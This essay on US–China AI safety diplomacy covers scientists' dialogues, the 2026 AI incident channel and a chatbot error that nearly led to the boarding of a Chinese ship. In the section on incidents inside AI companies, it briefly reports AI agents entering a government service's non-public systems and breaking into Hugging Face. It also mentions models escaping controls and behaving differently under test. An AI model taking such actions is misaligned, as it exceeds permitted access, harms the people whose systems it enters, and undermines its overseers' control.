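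The comparison is already dated, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump later cancelled. Subjects on which the countries already agree also may not be the best ones for experts to discuss. They are easier to talk about, but the experts would be more useful in an emergency if they had spent their time on difficult subjects, such as what a developer must disclose.

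### Whom the Chinese participants can reach

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese experts launched the association in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It links existing institutions and gives foreigners a point of contact. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not seem to test models, and the researchers could not identify any separate staff or budget.

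It matters because of the people behind it, most of whom belong to IDAIS. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired a science ministry committee on AI ethics. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings. President Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance. These positions are useful because academics in China often carry policy ideas to senior leaders.

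IDAIS participants have also met officials as a group, presenting their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives after the sessions in Beijing and Shanghai. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but it does not name them, and they may only have been polite, as officials usually are to famous visitors.

Singer and colleagues are cautious about how much influence this access brings. They describe concern about catastrophic risk as a minority position in Chinese AI policy, which prioritizes economic growth. They also suspect the government backed the association largely to gain a place in international discussions. The Chinese experts can probably get a message to someone important, but they would have to compete with ministries and companies that want AI to develop quickly.

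### Whom the Western participants can reach

The American side of the Brookings talks has plenty of government experience. Its leader, Colin Kahl, was under-secretary of defense for policy under Biden, and Ryan Hass helped run a state visit by Xi. Meserole now directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, so the group has a better link to American companies than IDAIS has through its signatories.

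Most of this experience is in the past, though. Kahl served in the administration that Trump replaced, and former officials cannot deliver a message to the president as Robert Kennedy could. David Edelman, another participant who has worked in government, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial talks could never have better access than official ones. He thought their advantage was time, because officials are too busy for hundred-hour discussions. Officials can also deny any connection with ideas that turn out badly, he said.

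IDAIS seems to have even less access in Washington. Its accounts of the first four meetings list no serving American official, although policymakers joined the scientists in Venice. Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, its two most famous Western members, work in Canada. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue appeared on a public panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The panel was a good way to reach American voters, but Sanders did not belong to the governing party.

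### Looking for a change in policy

The strongest public claim of influence concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Kahl said in 2025 that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had reached the same conclusion and were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation paid for the talks, went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

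Forrest's claim is hard to accept. The glossary appeared only three months before the presidents met, and the United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The talks could still have helped on the Chinese side, since Fu had the right connections. But neither man described anyone taking the idea to Xi, and a leader would want to keep control of his own missiles even without foreign scholars' advice.

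The Venice statement may have had a more traceable effect. In it, the scientists called for more scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. Five months later, the Chinese association's launch document contained both requests in nearly the same words, though the Chinese version is weaker and mentions early warning without any thresholds. The resemblance is not very surprising, because several of the same people were involved in both. It shows that Chinese participants were willing to repeat at least some of the language at an official summit under their association's name, but not that they persuaded anybody else.

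Chinese leaders have since used similar language. In April 2025 the Politburo discussed "risk warning, and emergency response" for AI, and in July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about preventing loss of control. Singer and colleagues thought the association's experts might be influencing the leadership. But China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for warning and response mechanisms in July 2023, three months before IDAIS first met, according to a quotation published by MIRI, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. In 2021 a Chinese ministry had published a call to keep AI under human control, on the advice of Xue's committee. Chinese experts could therefore bring these ideas to their government without IDAIS.

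Official summits explain some of the other changes at least as well as the dialogues do. Zhipu signed an international safety pledge two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement, but the pledge came from a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies later signed a domestic version. Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese association mainly to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes.

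None of these examples shows a government changing its policy because of a dialogue. One episode suggests that the expert talks had little effect even on diplomatic preparation. When the two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years. Hass nevertheless called the official meeting "shambolic", because the delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda, a problem that a few telephone calls between officials might have solved.

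### How far the comparison with Pugwash holds

Gardels presents IDAIS as a successor to Pugwash, which he credits with helping to bring about several arms control treaties. The record supports a more modest claim about Pugwash's role, since the governments had other reasons to sign. The comparison still helps in judging what the AI dialogues lack.

IDAIS held five meetings in two and a half years, about the same pace as Pugwash, which held its first five conferences in just over two years. But AI changes much faster than missiles did, and the most recent IDAIS meetings were nine or ten months apart, long enough for developers to replace the models that the scientists discussed.

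Both organisations published statements after their meetings. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks look more like Paul Doty's small Soviet–American group, which prepared papers in advance and met off the record. Privacy matters because participants who have to sign a final text will spend some of their time on wording they can defend at home. In Doty's group, Mikhail Millionshchikov could admit that he did not yet have the answers a Soviet leader would want.

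There is also less sign of persuasion at IDAIS than at Pugwash. The Soviet delegation at Pugwash at first disliked limits on missile defence, whereas the founders of IDAIS already agreed that advanced AI was dangerous. The best evidence that IDAIS members have moved closer on a difficult subject concerns models that anyone can download. In February 2025 Fu publicly disputed Bengio's warnings about them and argued that openness makes faults easier to find. Fourteen months later Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, which describes the release of such models as irreversible and recommends delaying the release of some of the most capable ones. Signing was awkward for Chinese scientists because Chinese companies make many of the leading downloadable models. However, Yao and Zhang may have held these views all along.

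The largest gap is in practical work between meetings. Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua for a safety seminar in March 2026, a month before the London meeting, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A seminar helps people stay in touch, but it involves much less practical work than installing seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Singapore has tested AI models for weaknesses with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so joint technical work with Chinese institutions is possible. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested that Americans and Chinese exchange methods for confining models safely and for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

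Pugwash did not have to deal with any equivalent of the AI companies, because governments owned the bombs. Edelman noted that no state has a monopoly on AI. A Soviet physicist who convinced a few leaders could change what the whole country built, but an AI scientist may also have to convince several competing firms. The firms' engineers will often know more about a dangerous model than any professor or official, at least in the first hours of an emergency.

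### Obstacles on both sides

American export rules already affect the network. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can send the academy without a licence. Three people who have led the academy signed IDAIS statements. Singer and colleagues think the listing could make work with the academy harder, though it does not forbid conversation. Members of Congress have also proposed limits on joint AI research with China.

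These restrictions reflect a reasonable worry. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, researchers have to work out what a successful attack requires, which is also useful to an attacker. American officials fear that technical cooperation would improve Chinese capabilities. The dialogues have mostly avoided the problem by discussing general principles, which carry little risk but are of limited use to someone who has to stop a particular model.

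Domestic politics also makes these dialogues harder. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Americans were accusing Chinese companies of stealing AI technology while the American and Chinese governments discussed an alert system for AI incidents. Years of building friendships at Tsinghua may make it harder for an American to be heard in Washington. Kyle Chan of Brookings says experts in Beijing need a "green light from the top" before they can engage seriously.

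The Brookings–Tsinghua talks moved online during the pandemic, when travel was hardest. Meserole thought they survived because the participants had already met over dinner. Xiao Qian, who helped start the talks on the Chinese side, said that each new round of sanctions made discussion harder, but the talks continued. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she noted that the two governments had gone more than two years after May 2024 without an official dialogue on AI. During that gap, American and Chinese specialists had few places other than these talks to compare their fears about AI.

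## The US–China AI incident channel and the place of scientists in an emergency

On 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for messages about AI incidents, ending the long gap in official talks. They have said very little about how the channel will work. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. That near miss is a concrete case for judging what such a channel could do and whether scientists who know one another could help.

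### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. Ryan Hass criticised this mismatch, and no second round followed.

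Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes that they agreed to start a dialogue between the governments. Lim and Kok report that the presidents discussed the idea without formalising it. Both accounts could be right if the presidents agreed in principle but fixed no date or agenda. At the end of August the Chinese government had not published any objectives for the talks, and Xiao thought this left the United States to shape much of the agenda.

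Meanwhile, the two countries quarrelled more over AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting the models' output. China called the accusation groundless.

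On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussion as part of trade consultations. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Economic officials were therefore handling tariffs and AI warnings together. This gave the AI talks powerful sponsors but also meant that a trade dispute could easily interrupt them.

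Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The two governments announced the channel the next day in separate statements. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. An accident involving both AI and armed forces could therefore fall under either arrangement.

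### What the governments have settled

The governments have not agreed on a name for the subject. The White House statement quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) refers to "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese statement refers to AI.

| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
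| Purpose of the channel | serious incidents involving either side's SI models | AI-related incidents |
| Deadline for a warning | none, though Bessent wants it to be swift | none |
| What counts as serious | undefined | undefined |
| Who staffs the line | unannounced | unannounced |
| Duty to reply | none announced | none announced |

The names could matter in practice. A mistake by an ordinary office chatbot is an AI-related incident, but an American official might not consider the chatbot an SI model. The two governments may also disagree about which kinds of harm are serious. Lonergan points out that Beijing sees AI as a possible danger to the party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want a warning about politically damaging output that Americans would not think to report.

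EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described a channel for rapid warnings and wanted the dialogue to cover the assessment of advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the line, what it should be used to report, or how to respond to a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

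Chinese negotiators apparently saw the same gaps. In early October a Chinese state-media account published Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which quotes people close to the negotiations as saying that time had been short and the two sides would take up the specifics in November. It lists the main questions: which situations count as a major risk, which events a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. A penalty for not reporting would go well beyond the September statements. Lonergan describes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure with no enforcement or verification. The piece may reflect official thinking but does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

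It is uncertain whether the November round took place. Neither government had announced a date by the 17th. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, when Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the round as due that month. The officials may have met in the last week of November, but without confirmation, the threshold, staffing and duty to reply remain open questions.

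### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the cargo ship story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, two days before Bessent met He. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulating in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

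*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

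CNN relied on four unnamed sources, only two of whom described the preparations to board, and the military did not comment. One source said the report "almost started a war". CNN itself was more cautious, saying that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked spiraling into an armed conflict" (quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026). The more cautious wording seems about right, because navies sometimes board foreign ships without starting a war and nobody can say how Beijing would have responded.

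The incident channel did not exist that spring, and in the end nobody needed it. But if officials had checked the intelligence an hour later, Americans would already have boarded the ship and might have hurt someone. Washington would then have had to find the error, explain it to Beijing and be believed, while both governments decided what to do next.

A scientist outside the government had almost no way to detect the error, because the evidence was in secret files and a Chinese scientist would not have known that the report existed. The people who had loaded the ship could have corrected the error most easily, but the Americans could not ask them without revealing the operation. Scientists could have helped months earlier by teaching officials how chatbots fail and which checks catch their mistakes. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations had no single standard for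 checking AI output, and writing one would not require contacts abroad.

Explaining the error is work for a specialist. The chatbot might have invented the identification, misread a genuine document or relied on planted information. Planted information would point to a hostile act, while an invention would mean that the chatbot could have produced other false reports. A specialist could ask the chatbot the same question again, compare its answers with the sources and look for the point where the sources no longer supported them. The second use of AI made this harder, because a guess in the standard format looked like finished analysis.

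But the specialist would need access to the system. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, notes that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If it was commercial, the company's engineers might have records of what happened. If it ran on a secret network, only people with security clearance could investigate. Without access, even a famous professor could say that such errors are common but not what went wrong in this case.

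No scientist could authorise the message to Beijing. The full explanation would have revealed that the United States was using secret intelligence to examine the cargo of a Chinese ship, and an American scientist who passed this to a friend in China might have committed a crime. The government would also have had to choose which line to use. Because an armed boarding is primarily a military matter, the sensible first message would have gone to the Chinese armed forces and said only that the Americans had acted on false information and were leaving. Johnson's hotline message about the *Liberty* in 1967 was similarly brief. Officials could have sent the explanation about the chatbot later, through the AI channel.

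Beijing would have had good reason to doubt that explanation, because a government that has just boarded another country's ship has an interest in blaming a machine. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing rejected Washington's explanation that the attack was an accident caused by faulty maps.

A scientist known to both sides could help most here. A Chinese specialist trusted by the leadership could confirm that chatbots make such mistakes and examine any records the Americans supplied. If an American from one of the unofficial dialogues had investigated the failure, the specialist could ask them difficult questions and tell the leadership how candid the American had been in the past. But even an honest colleague may have seen only part of the file. Chinese leaders could also accept that the chatbot had failed and still suspect that American commanders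 had known the report was weak and wanted to board the ship anyway, a suspicion that expertise in AI could not resolve.

When the real story came out, Chinese analysts accepted it and used it to argue for cooperation. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, told Feng that the advantages of military AI bring risks when speed comes before verification. But the story was easy to believe because American journalists had revealed it, it embarrassed the Pentagon, and nobody had boarded the ship. Beijing would probably be much more suspicious of an official American message sent after a sailor had died.

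Only commanders could halt the boarding, and only political leaders could decide how to respond to it. A scientist could tell them whether the same fault was likely to have affected other reports. If so, they would have a good reason to suspend operations based on those reports. The scientist would be advising their own government, and with aircraft already in the air, there might also be no time to find the right person to do so.

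### Incidents inside AI companies

The cargo ship is an unfavourable case for scientists because the secrets belonged to the military. Two other incidents in 2026 began with an AI company's own systems. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individuals. In July, a group of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

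If either incident had affected a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would very likely have suspected the American government. OpenAI's engineers would then have been the most useful people, because they could have explained what task the system had been given, which computers it had used and how to shut it out. Chinese defenders could have checked some of this against records on their own machines, so they would not have had to rely entirely on trust. The American government would still have had to decide whether to pass on the information, but it would have had fewer military secrets to protect than in the case of the ship.

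Xiao uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for international cooperation, because an open-source model made by the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the agents. This is weaker support than it seems, because anyone can download and run an open model without speaking to its makers. A better argument from the incident is that only the company that had built the agents could explain what they were doing.

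### The expertise–authority gap

Xiao calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist safety groups have most of the advanced knowledge about AI risks, while governments have the power to make policy and manage national crises. An official who receives a warning may not understand it, and the engineer who understands it has no authority to respond. Xiao thinks both countries need more expertise within government and more regular contact between officials and outside specialists.

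Her practical proposal is modest. The relevant agencies in each country would first name AI emergency contact points, and the governments could later develop these into a more formal system for crises. She would like them to exchange messages about:

- major AI safety incidents
- unexpected behaviour by advanced models
- serious cyber incidents involving AI
- large failures that affect critical infrastructure
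- newly discovered vulnerabilities

Xiao also proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare methods for testing models, classifying risks and reporting incidents. It would be more useful in an emergency than an occasional conference, because its members would already know which records to ask for and have their governments' approval to talk to the other side. The group could also draft the threshold that the September statements left out.

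Naming contact points is not enough, because a telephone number at a ministry connects two officials who may both lack the necessary knowledge. Each official would also need a list of engineers to call at any hour, and prior permission to let some of them speak to their counterparts in the other country. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, considers the absence of companies a key weakness of the American plan. IDAIS does little to make up for that absence, since it has hardly any members from American AI companies.

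Xiao published these proposals on 31 August, three weeks before Bessent announced the American plan, but there is no evidence that she influenced it. An incident line is a familiar idea, and the break-in at Hugging Face had given officials a new reason to want one. The two governments would probably have announced something similar without any scientists' dialogue. Experts are more likely to affect the details, on which the governments have so far agreed very little. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, also wants designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. He argues that the two countries do not need to trust each other first and only have to recognise that both are vulnerable.

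Xiao is more pessimistic about the contacts themselves. She writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and need places to disagree openly without worrying about future travel, their reputations or trouble with regulators. Online platforms or meetings in other countries could provide this. Xiao helped to start such a dialogue, so she has an interest in its survival. But her worry also applies to emergencies, because a researcher who fears an investigation for attending a seminar will be even less willing to take a call from abroad during a crisis.

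### Leaks, deception and silence

A useful warning has to contain details, but those details may help a rival. If the United States told China how someone had got an American model to escape its controls, China could learn to do the same. Officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying American models will not want to tell China how those models work. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. In an emergency, a government could describe an incident's effects and how to protect against them, but leave out the method. Scientists could help write such a message, though the other side will find it harder to believe without the details.

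A government could also lie. It might call a deliberate cyberattack an accident, or report a minor incident to see how the other side investigates. The September arrangement provides no way to check these reports. A respected scientist could make the problem worse by sincerely repeating a false account, as Georgi Bolshakov may have done in 1962. The best protection is for reports to include evidence that the receiving country can test for itself, such as the addresses of computers an escaped agent has used.

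A well-meaning engineer who learns of a dangerous failure might also cause trouble by warning a friend in the other country before the government has decided anything. The friend could mistake the warning for an official message, as Washington did after John Scali's lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov. Chinese officials might assume that the American caller had approval from above, because a Chinese expert would need it. It would be safer for the governments to send the warning themselves and then let named specialists discuss only its technical content.

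The simplest objection is that nobody may answer. Lim and Kok recall that after the Belgrade bombing in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Harjani thinks the two countries can easily set up a notification system but doubts whether they will use it effectively. An official on duty may have no authority to reply until senior leaders have met, or may not know what has happened. The other government could take the silence as a sign of guilt. A rule that each side must acknowledge a message within an hour, even if it has nothing else to say, would reduce this danger with little effort.

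A scientist with good connections might help if the silence came from confusion. One of the government advisers in the unofficial dialogues could ask an official in Beijing to check that someone had read the message. But if Beijing had decided not to answer, its scientists would also need permission to answer.
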